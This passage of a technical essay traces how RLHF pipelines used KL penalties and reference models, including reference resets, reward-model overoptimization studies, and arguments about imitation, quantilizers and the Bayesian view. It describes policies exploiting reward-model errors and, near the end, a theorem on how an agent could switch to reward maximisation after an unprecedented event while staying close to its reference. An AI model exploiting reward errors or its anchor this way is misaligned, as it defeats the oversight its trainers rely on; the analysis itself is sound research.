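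Some developers now address forgetting by replaying data from later stages of training. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning the Nemotron 3 Super model on new tasks mixed with part of its original post-training data and responses from the unmodified model. This data preserves instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning, whereas InstructGPT's pretraining passages preserved the ability to predict general text. The two reports show that developers still used replay in 2025 and 2026, but they are too few to show how common it was.

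## Repeated rounds and moving the reference model

The KL penalty and the pretraining mix both keep the policy close to something that stays fixed throughout a run. But the reward model goes out of date as the policy's responses become less like those it was trained on. The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model, and run another round of reinforcement learning.

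Researchers call such procedures "iterative" or "online", but neither term specifies what happens to the policy and the reference model between rounds. The table shows the three main possibilities. "Original model" means the model the first round started from, such as an SFT model.

| Design | Starting point of a new round | Reference model in a new round |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The original model | The original model |
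| Continuation | The latest policy | The original model |
| Reference reset | The latest policy | The latest policy |

With a restart or a continuation, the penalty still measures divergence from the same imitation-trained model. Resetting the reference returns the measured divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer applies to what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

### Continuous data collection in 2019

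Ziegler and colleagues used continuation for most of their summarisation runs. Labelers judged samples from the current policy while PPO was still running. The researchers trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times during the run. Each time, they initialised it from ρ with a new final layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. They collected labels faster at the beginning, and had three-quarters of the labels gathered during PPO by the halfway point. The policy continued training from its current weights, while ρ stayed fixed. They normalised each new reward model's scores on ρ's responses, so a fixed β kept roughly the same strength throughout.

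New labels helped with summaries. With 60,000 labels, labelers preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles over those of the offline model, which was trained only on comparisons of ρ's output. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which does not match its results table.) On the two style tasks, the online and offline models were practically tied, probably because the style policies' KL targets had kept them close enough to ρ for a reward model trained on ρ's samples to stay reliable.

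Despite the better summaries, the researchers decided not to train online again. A bug in data collection, reward modelling or PPO could break the whole run, and they often had to switch a job to offline training temporarily to debug it. A poor labeler's choices might also have trained the reward model before anyone noticed. The summarisers trained without human-written examples had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The researchers suspected that labelers were rewarding copying because it is quick to check, and they blamed the online setting for their not catching this.

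They proposed collecting data in batches instead. Researchers would gather comparisons of ρ's samples, train a reward model on them, freeze it, and fine-tune the policy. They would then collect a new batch from the trained policy and repeat. They could retrain the reward model from scratch on all the data collected so far. The proposal does not specify whether the second round of PPO starts from ρ or from the trained policy, or which of the two serves as the reference model.

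The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, is hardly more specific. It says researchers can repeat the last two steps continuously, collecting comparisons on the best current policy and using them to train a new reward model "and then a new policy". That phrase suggests a restart, but the description of the cycle doesn't give the starting point or the reference model. Repetition was also limited in practice, since most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO policies.

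### Anthropic's weekly retraining

Anthropic started every new policy from the context-distilled model, which also remained the reference for the penalty. Bai and colleagues explain that they use "online" in an unusual sense, because "we retrain a new model per iteration" instead of training the same model further.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes updating the models about once a week for roughly five weeks. In each cycle, the researchers trained the best policy they could, let crowdworkers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. This produced 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none for harmlessness. The earlier helpfulness data consisted of 44,000 comparisons from the context-distilled model and 52,000 from best-of-N sampling, usually with N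 = 16.

Bai and colleagues wanted this data because their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few examples. A policy trained to score well could supply more of them. The new comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first set of data, 70% of those from the second, and 67% of those from the RLHF policies.

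One danger was that each policy would produce a narrower range of responses than the one before, because RLHF tends to reduce variety. If crowdworkers had seen only the latest policy, each new reward model would have been trained on a narrower range of behaviour. The researchers partly dealt with this by deploying several snapshots of the policy at once, from different stages of training and different weeks.

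Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online models to models trained on the earlier data alone, but the online models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two 52-billion-parameter policies with otherwise identical settings. The first used a reward model trained on the 44,000 comparisons from the context-distilled model. The second used a reward model trained on the same total number of comparisons, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy.

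The fresh comparisons therefore helped even though both policies started from the same point and used the same reference model. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the crowdworkers, whose skill probably grew over the project. But the result shows that a pipeline can gain from repeated rounds without changing its reference model.

Restarting probably did more than Anthropic's very small KL penalty to keep these policies close to the reference model. Each new policy started at zero divergence and had only one training run to move away, whereas five weeks of continued training could have taken a policy much further.

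### Llama 2-Chat

Meta trained five versions of its chat model, from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, as new batches of human comparisons arrived and its reward models improved. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the procedure, which relied mainly on rejection sampling. The researchers applied best-of-N sampling to the most recent model and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring responses as if they were human demonstrations. They sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on its selected responses.

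Up to version 4, the researchers used only rejection sampling. Afterward, they also ran PPO on the resulting model before sampling again. The PPO stage used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Since the researchers rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of about 1, one standard deviation of reward offset about 100 nats of divergence for the smaller models and 200 for the larger ones. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers, the same reward had offset 10 or 33 nats. Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations with batches of 512, and the researchers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

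Llama 2-Chat is hard to assign to one of the three designs. The phrase "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version", in a remark about sampling temperature, suggests a restart. But the training data came from the latest model, so much of its behaviour carried over even if its parameters did not. The penalty measures divergence from "the original policy", which could be the pretrained model, the SFT model, or the rejection-sampling model from which PPO started. If it was the rejection-sampling model, the reference moved with every version that used PPO.

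Rejection sampling has no KL penalty, and repeated rounds compound in a similar way to reference resets. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the best of K samples perfectly, and researchers then take the best of K samples from the new model. Each new sample is already equivalent to the best of K from the original model, so under the same reward model, the result is equivalent to the best of K² original samples. With K = 10, the best-of-N formula gives a divergence from the original model of 1.4 nats after one round and 5.9 nats after three, which amount to the best of 1,000. Meta changed its reward models between versions, so its rounds would not have compounded in exactly this way.

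Up to version 3, each model learned only from samples that its immediate predecessor had written. The researchers noticed that version 3 was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines, so from then on they added the best samples from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures.

Reusing old samples keeps the model near its own earlier versions, much as InstructGPT's pretraining mix kept that model near general text. Version 3's trouble with rhyme also shows how a model can lose an ability over repeated rounds without anyone selecting against it. If few of the chosen responses display a skill, it becomes a little rarer in each round, and the next model has fewer examples to learn from.

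Meta also checked for overoptimization by scoring its models with a second, more general reward model trained on public data. The researchers saw no sign that their main reward models were drifting away from human preferences, and suggested that the repeated updates might help prevent this. They did not test this explanation by training for as long against a single reward model.

### DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

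*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, explicitly resets the reference model. It introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO that later became common for training models to reason. PPO needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

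GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss. For each token, with u standing for the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, it estimates the divergence as

$$u-\log u-1.$$

The earlier penalty used only the middle term, −log u, which can be negative for a single token. The new estimate is never negative. Its average is still the KL divergence because u averages 1 over the policy's own samples, which makes the two extra terms cancel.

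In the iterative version of GRPO, each round begins by copying the current policy into the reference model. The policy then trains for a fixed number of steps. Afterward, the researchers use its answers to build new training data for the reward model and continue training that model on the new data, with 10% of the older data mixed in.

*DeepSeekMath* explains that the reward model needs updating because an old one may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. It gives no separate reason for moving the reference. One possible reason is that the reference keeps the policy where the reward model can be trusted, as Stiennon and colleagues had argued for summaries. If the new reward model learned from the latest policy's answers, that policy is a sensible new reference. This would justify moving the reference when the reward model is updated, but not when it stays the same.

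The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. It reached 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The iterative procedure changes the reward model and the reference model together, so when results improve from one round to the next, it is unclear which change was responsible.

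*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a reason for resetting the reference model. Training a model to write long chains of reasoning can take thousands of steps, over which the policy may move far from the initial reference. The researchers therefore periodically updated the reference to the latest policy, which they describe as balancing how widely the policy can explore with how stable the training is.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to control the policy's distance from ρ. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a large distance from the starting model is an expected result of long training, and the penalty only has to keep the policy from moving too far between updates of the reference. This makes the penalty more like the 2017 PPO penalty, which measured divergence from the policy just before each update.

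The table assigns each system to a design as far as its own paper allows.

| System | Design | What remains unsettled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online summarisers, 2019 | Continuation | Nothing | Ziegler and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Possibly restart | Starting point and reference of later rounds | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Restart | Nothing | Bai and colleagues |
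| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | Apparently restart, with data from the latest model | Which model the penalty refers to | *Llama 2* |
| Iterative GRPO, 2024 | Reference reset | Nothing | *DeepSeekMath* |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Reference reset | Nothing | *DeepSeek-R1* |

### How resets add up

The optimal-policy formula shows what repeated resets do. Assume that the reward r stays the same and that each round trains until the policy reaches its optimum. The first round gives

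$$\pi_1(y|x)\propto\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so the same formula applies with π₁ in place of ρ:

$$\pi_2(y|x)\propto\pi_1(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\propto\rho(y|x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Every further round contributes another factor of e^(r/β), and after k rounds

$$\pi_k(y|x)\propto\rho(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}=\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/k)}.$$

A single round with a coefficient of β/k would produce the same policy. For example, five rounds at β = 0.05 have the same optimum as one round at 0.01. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation.

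Suppose the original model gives one type of response a probability of 10%, the reward is 1 for this type and 0 for everything else, and β = 1. The odds of the rewarded type start at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by e.

| Rounds completed | Probability of the rewarded type | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
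| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

Each round looks conservative when measured against the current reference. The final divergence is never above 0.12 nats, and the five final values add up to 0.42. Yet the policy ends nearly 2 nats from the original model, because adding the KL divergences from successive rounds does not give the total. With a restart or a continuation, the policy would reach 23% in the first round and stay there in later rounds.

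The accumulated KL divergence can grow with the square of the number of rounds. In the earlier illustration with normally distributed scores, each round raises the average score by 1/β, so k rounds raise it by k/β. The KL divergence is half the square of this increase, so five rounds of 6 nats each would leave the policy 150 nats from the original model. The square root of the KL divergence, which Bai and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used as their measure, adds up exactly across rounds if they all push in the same direction.

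Resets weaken the protection against strange text in the same proportion. In the earlier example, gibberish needed a reward lead of 15 standard deviations to become as common as an ordinary sentence. After five rounds with resets, a lead of three standard deviations would be enough.

In practice, a new reward model often accompanies each round. If the reward models are r₁ to r_k, a fully trained policy with resets is proportional to

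$$\rho(y|x)\,e^{(r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_k(x,y))/\beta},$$

whereas a restart or a continuation gives ρ e^(r_k/β), which depends only on the latest reward model. A restart therefore discards an early reward model's mistake as soon as a later one corrects it. With resets, the mistake stays in the sum. Later reward models dilute it if they score those responses correctly, but a mistake that all of them share becomes stronger with every round. Reward models trained on the same labelers' choices are likely to share some mistakes.

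All of this assumes that each round reaches its optimum, but real rounds can stop far short of it. Suppose a GRPO run gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts right answers at least 2 units above wrong ones. At DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, this gap offsets 50 nats, so one fully trained round would make wrong answers extremely rare on any question the reference model could sometimes solve, and resets would add almost nothing. If resets help in such a run, they must do so by changing how training proceeds, since the run wouldn't reach the optimum with or without them.

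### Resets in prolonged training

In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used resets to prolong training. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Programs could check most of the answers, so the reward did not come from a model of human preferences. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs.

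The researchers found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, until the policy hardly changed. When scores on held-out tasks fell or stopped improving, they did what they call a hard reset, replacing the reference with a more recent snapshot of the policy and clearing the optimizer's record of past gradients.

The KL term's ability to dominate is surprising because β was only 0.0001, so one unit of reward offsets 10,000 nats. Part of the explanation may be how GRPO estimates the divergence. If the reference model assigns a token 10,000 times the probability that the policy does, u is 10,000 and the estimate is about 9,990, whereas the logarithm of u is only 9.2. Multiplied by β, the estimate is about 1, as much as the whole reward for a correct answer. The policy seldom samples a token to which it assigns such a low probability, but a few such tokens could produce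 a spike in the measured divergence, and *Scaling Up RL* does report spikes.

The study's clearest example comes from the end of the first run. When the researchers continued that run without a reset, the score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. When they did a hard reset and resumed training with the same settings, the held-out scores kept improving. They reset twice more around the sixth and seventh runs, when they also doubled the number of answers sampled per question from 16 to 32.

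By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the requested format, which the original model had often ignored.

These results show that a long run with resets can succeed, but they provide little evidence about the effect of moving the reference. Every hard reset also cleared the optimizer state, which could by itself fix some kinds of instability. Several later runs also changed the data, the reward or the permitted length of answers. A dominant penalty should stall learning, so it does not readily explain a sudden fall in the Codeforces score. The study did not include a run that changed only the reference, or one that kept the reference and lowered β.

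### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference model with keeping the original reference and using a smaller β. If resets helped only because they loosened the penalty, the smaller β should work as well, since the two methods have the same optimum.

They used the Reddit summarisation task and, like Gao and colleagues, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries with this model and trained a smaller reward model on them. They then trained four policies with a form of GRPO, starting from SFT models. In the runs with resets, they usually replaced the reference model every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model scored above the reference summaries.

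| Model | SFT | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Training with resets did better by 8 to 16 percentage points in three cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. The smaller Pythia model trained with resets did better than the larger one trained without them.

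The researchers had tuned β for each method. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The larger values fit the derivation, because a policy trained over several rounds needs a stronger penalty in each one. With a fixed reference, no value they tried matched the resets on a plot of gold score against divergence from the initial model.

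A direct comparison used β = 0.06 without resets and β = 0.3 with them. Five rounds at 0.3 have the same optimum as one round at 0.06. After 1,200 steps, or six rounds, the scores from the training reward model were roughly similar, as expected from the derivation. The policy trained with resets had clearly better gold scores, so it had overoptimized less for about the same training reward.

Another possibility was that the penalty should start strong and weaken over time. To test this, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference model and used a coefficient of β/i in round i, which has the same optimum in every round as resetting the reference. This worked noticeably better than a fixed β but not as well as the resets.

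These comparisons are the best available evidence that the position of the reference matters in its own right. A stronger penalty had not changed the curve of gold score against KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs, but moving the reference gave a better curve. Methods with the same optimum also produced policies of different quality, which confirms that the derivation is a poor guide to real training.

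Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the reward around the policy. They argue that policies often exploit a reward model by finding a sharp peak, where a small change in behaviour would lose the high score. If the true quality of a response varies smoothly, a sharp peak in the score is likely to be an error in the reward model. The reward model should be more accurate on a broad, flat peak.

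They tracked this during training of the smaller Pythia model. At the start of each round, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. The policy's sharpness, measured by how much the average reward dropped when they slightly disturbed the model's parameters, also fell, as did the reward model's error on the policy's current responses. Each new round therefore started where the reward model was more accurate. This would explain why longer rounds gave better results, although rounds of 400 steps took too much compute to use regularly.

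They offer a simpler explanation for the β/i schedule. A reset pulls the policy toward the good region reached in the previous round, while the schedule keeps pulling it toward the original model, but less strongly. This explanation does not require flat peaks, and the experiments do not show which of the two explanations is correct.

The researchers acknowledge gaps in the mathematical argument for flatness. It assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed, whereas a language model chooses among separate tokens. A policy could also settle on a peak that is flat but wrong. They tested the idea more directly by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients. On other tasks, this generally beat both a fixed KL penalty and resets. But in a side experiment with the smaller Pythia model on the Reddit task, the gradient penalty scored at most 58.4%, compared with 78.1%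 for resets. The comparison is rough because the runs may have differed in length, but it suggests that resets do more than keep the gradient small.

Resets did not consistently beat a fixed KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, when GPT-4.1 Nano judged the responses of three sizes of Qwen 2.5. With three billion parameters, the fixed penalty won 52.8% of comparisons and resets won 49.2%. The corresponding figures were 27.6% and 27.1% with 1.5 billion parameters, and 16.9% and 17.4% with 0.5 billion. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the middle size, resets did worse in one repetition and better in the other, which had the most accurate reward model. These runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and often stopped earlier, so they included only a few resets.

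Resets also did not consistently improve Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On the Reddit task, DPO with resets did worse than ordinary DPO for both Pythia models and better for both Qwen models, in each case by less than two percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that without a reward model there are no sharp peaks to avoid.

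Their paper also describes Elastic Reset, an earlier method with a similar name. Elastic Reset periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its own past parameters, then resets that average to the initial model. This pulls the policy back toward the initial model, whereas a reference reset allows it to move further away.

Some recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty, so there is no reference model to choose. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, as examples, while Kimi K2 kept the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping it suits pretrained models that haven't yet learned step-by-step reasoning, but that a small penalty still helps when training starts from a model that already reasons well.

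## What the designers said the anchor was for, and what others read into it

The papers that introduced these anchors gave short, practical reasons for them. Readers have since found broader ideas in the same formulas. One is that an assistant kept close to a model of human text will behave roughly as people do, and will therefore be safer.

### Reasons stated at the time

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. Two were to encourage varied output and to keep the policy where the reward model is valid, and Stiennon and colleagues repeated both a year later. The third applied only to the style tasks. There, the researchers asked labelers to judge style and relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance, so the penalty was part of the task definition.

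The labelers' instructions show how much was left to the reference model. For sentiment, labelers considered the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events. For description, they judged how many physical details a continuation had and how vivid they were. Neither set of instructions told them to check that the continuation made sense or followed from the excerpt. The penalty in effect covered this by keeping the model close to GPT-2, which had learned how books usually continue. Imitation was useful here, but for the quality of the prose rather than the model's conduct. The instructions for summaries did cover sense and accuracy, so the penalty was less necessary there.

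*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* presents the KL penalty as a way to limit overoptimization, and the pretraining mix as a way to avoid an alignment tax that would discourage developers from aligning highly capable future systems. The second purpose is the only stated reason that concerns the safety of future AI, and it is about developers' incentives. It justifies keeping GPT-3's abilities without implying that GPT-3's behaviour is worth imitating.

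The InstructGPT researchers called the objective of predicting web text "misaligned" because it differs from following instructions helpfully and safely. They placed their long-term hopes in human feedback, which they saw as a building block for aligning superhuman systems. Ziegler and colleagues also linked their work to safety, because proposed methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, would need people and models to communicate.

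None of these reasons is a general argument that imitation is a safe design. The worry about the reward model, for instance, applies to any reference model whose output the labelers had compared, whether or not it imitated people.

### Approval and mimicry

Well before he co-wrote OpenAI's papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022, Paul Christiano had thought about imitation as a route to safe AI. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), he argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine learning systems, since object recognition systems copy human labelers and translation systems copy human translators. He had also worked out an alternative, the approval-directed agent.

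An approval-directed agent takes the action it estimates a human overseer would rate most highly after thinking at length, whereas a goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to lead to the best outcome. Christiano hoped that approval-directed agents would fail more gently. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, but it has no separate goal to pursue against the overseer's wishes.

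RLHF closely resembles approval-direction, with the reward model's score in place of the overseer's rating. One large difference is that the labelers do not think at length. But approval-direction does not require the agent to act as a human would. The agent should take an action that no person would have thought of, provided the overseer would approve. Christiano's idea therefore corresponds to the reward in these pipelines, not to the anchor.

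The idea that does correspond to the anchor is mimicry, which Christiano rejected. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from his blog on AI control, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such an AI won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thought this was an exceptionally simple and robust way to rule out most catastrophes, and he had answers to the obvious objections. To make the AI's situation match the person's, the person could operate the AI's controls remotely. For tasks too hard for a person alone, the AI could copy a person who had help from another AI.

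He objected that people and machines have different abilities. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds on 95% of tries, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. By most natural measures, including KL divergence, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

In the order of KL divergence that RLHF uses, a robot that always fails has a divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, from the person. If the robot stacks the blocks slowly even once in a thousand tries, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks them slowly.

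Christiano concluded that imitation offers no guarantee when the machine can't match the human, and that it was sensible to fall back on maximizing something else, such as a rater's score. The worst of the block problem doesn't arise in the early pipelines, because the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model. The mismatch arises a step earlier, when a language model learns from people whose knowledge it lacks. If labelers answer confidently because they know the answer, the model may learn to sound confident even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Anthropic's context distillation avoided this because the model imitated its own prompted predictions.

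Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes Christiano's attempted fix. A person and an AI both attempt a task, and an evaluator tries to tell their attempts apart. The person must complete the task while passing for the AI, and the AI only tries to pass for the person. The AI isn't rewarded for results in the world, so the person does any planning toward them. However, the AI can learn only what both can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the AI cannot learn to move at all. RLHF's demonstrators got no such feedback on how to make their answers easy to imitate.

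### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a way to optimise a little without leaving trusted behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe it as closely related to KL regularization. A quantilizer samples from a trusted distribution ρ, but only from the highest-scoring fraction q of it:

$$\pi_q(y)=\begin{cases}\rho(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

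No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. It follows that for any cost c(y) that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_q}[c(y)]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}[c(y)].$$

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what the trusted distribution would cause. The bound's main attraction is that it holds even if nobody can write down the cost function. It needs only a trusted distribution that rarely causes much harm.

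A quantilizer's KL divergence from ρ is log(1/q), so it can be compared with a KL-limited policy. A KL limit constrains the average log-ratio but puts no comparable ceiling on the probability of any single response. The table shows the highest chance that a harmful response with a one-in-a-million chance under ρ could reach at the same divergence.

| KL divergence (nats) | Quantilizer's q | Highest chance, quantilizer | Highest chance, KL limit only |
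|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 in 10 | 0.001% | 20% |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 0.04% | 48% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 2.2% | 76% |

The KL-penalised policy reaches the figures in the last column only if the reward model overrates the harmful response, but a small error can be enough. At Stiennon and colleagues' β of 0.05, if the harmful response scores 0.62 points higher than all the others and they all score the same, its probability rises from one in a million to 20%.

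Best-of-N sampling is closer to a quantilizer in this respect. A response is at most N times as likely to appear among N samples as in one, so best-of-64 can't make any response more than 64 times as likely.

The quantilizer's guarantee weakens quickly, however. At 10 nats, the target for the 2019 sentiment task, a quantilizer could always do something that the trusted distribution did once in 22,000 tries. The guarantee is useful at a few nats, and several early policies went further.

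### The penalty as part of the goal

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave the anchor a larger role than its designers had. If training only maximises reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse, and it happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In Korbak's blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris", and nothing extra for repeating it, still learned to write "Paris" as often as possible.

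Korbak and colleagues read the formula for the optimal penalised policy as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponential factor as the evidence from the reward, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Training the policy toward that posterior is then a form of variational inference, a standard technique. Lambert points out that the equivalence holds only when the penalty is used, so it does not cover all recent reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

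On this reading, removing the penalty changes the goal from a distribution over good texts to a single text. The reading also separates two decisions that RLHF combines, which distribution the designers want and how to approximate it. Designers who want a model that never curses could define the target as the reference model's distribution with every cursing text removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. They could then train a model toward that target, or sample from the reference model and discard any text that curses.

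Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence penalty rather than reward maximisation. They reason that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. The first claim is too strong, because Gao and colleagues' unpenalised policies followed the same curve of quality against divergence as their penalised ones, so stopping training in time can also prevent collapse.

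The small coefficients of the period also fit poorly with the Bayesian reading, because they imply a stronger update than a careful Bayesian would make on one reward model. If the reward r is on a log-odds scale, e^r is roughly the weight of evidence in one judgment. Dividing r by β raises that weight to the power 1/β, as though 1/β independent judges had all reached the same verdict. Stiennon and colleagues' β of 0.05 corresponds to 20 judges, and Anthropic's 0.001 to 1,000. Resetting the reference model counts the same evidence again.

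Such settings also weaken the claim that the anchor preserves variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common conditions, such as a weak penalty, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. At β = 0.02, a response that scores 0.1 points above an equally common one becomes about 150 times as likely. Even a perfectly trained policy would then show little variety. Korbak and colleagues could fairly reply that the target was badly chosen, and that their framework at least makes this visible.

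They concede that the framework gives little help in choosing settings and does not yet explain the square-root relation in Bai and colleagues' runs, although the optimal policy for normally distributed scores shows the same relation.

A reply to the blog version appears to be Christiano's, because a later commenter attributes its argument to "Paul". It is the closest thing to a designer's own assessment of the imitation view. He agreed that separating the target from the approximation was valuable, but he found staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack". If designers want ten varied answers, he would rather they reward variety. He wanted the KL term for two reasons, to keep the policy exploring and to make it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. He also speculated that slow change might help a human overseer with limited abilities.

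Christiano credited Jacob Hilton, another co-author of the InstructGPT paper, with the point that many methods would be good enough for now. He seems to have meant a comment in which Hilton said that developers could drop the KL term from the reward if they tuned PPO well, because PPO already controls how fast the policy changes.

Another commenter came closer than any of the designers to making a general case for imitation. The commenter and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether people would eventually give good feedback even on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth. Christiano seemed to expect that they would, and the commenter did not. The commenter argued that if the feedback stays bad, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimising for it. And if people want a model that predicts the world well, closeness to data is the goal rather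 than a hack. The less one trusts human ratings, the more one needs from the anchor, and the more it matters what the reference model has learned.

### Whom the reference model imitates

The early reference models imitated different things: novels and web pages in 2019, Reddit users' summaries in 2020, and, in Anthropic's case, a pretrained model's prediction of how a polite fictional assistant would continue. InstructGPT's reference model learned from demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts, with some pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed OpenAI's written instructions and agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

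The InstructGPT researchers wrote that the model follows the preferences of the contractors who labeled its training data, of the researchers who instructed them and, through the choice of prompts, of OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They also prioritized helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size. A policy kept close to demonstrations written under such a rule will also tend to comply with harmful requests.

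A defender of imitation can answer that the safety argument requires only that the demonstrators would never do the particular catastrophic thing, which is a much lower standard than wise conduct. Contractors who had passed a screening test on recognising harmful content plausibly meet it, but the web as a whole does not, since it includes recipes for crimes and the speeches of fictional villains. For this purpose, a reference model trained on demonstrations is much better than a raw pretrained one, and mixing pretraining data into InstructGPT's training was counterproductive. Even so, the sign-flip bug of 2019 had already shown that a policy could stay near human prose while writing what labelers liked least.

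### When the reference model is unsure

Cohen and colleagues accept the defender's premise that the demonstrators would never do the harmful thing. But the KL penalty measures distance from a *model* of the demonstrators, which only estimates what they would do.

Imitation training makes the divergence KL(people, reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy, reference) small, but together they don't bound KL(policy, people). If people never take a certain action, the reference model might still give it a 1% chance because the training data was too limited to rule it out. A policy identical to the reference model would then have zero divergence from that model but infinite divergence from the people.

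Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. They take an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis about how people act, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts reward-maximising actions. Data from before the event fits both equally well. If the variant's program is n bits longer, the predictor gives it at least 2^(−n) times the original's weight. After the event, a policy can therefore switch to maximising reward while adding only about n bits, or 0.69n nats, in total to its KL divergence from the predictor.

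Maximising a sum of rewards takes little code to describe, so n need not be large. More demonstrations barely help, because they make simple unprecedented events rarer more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

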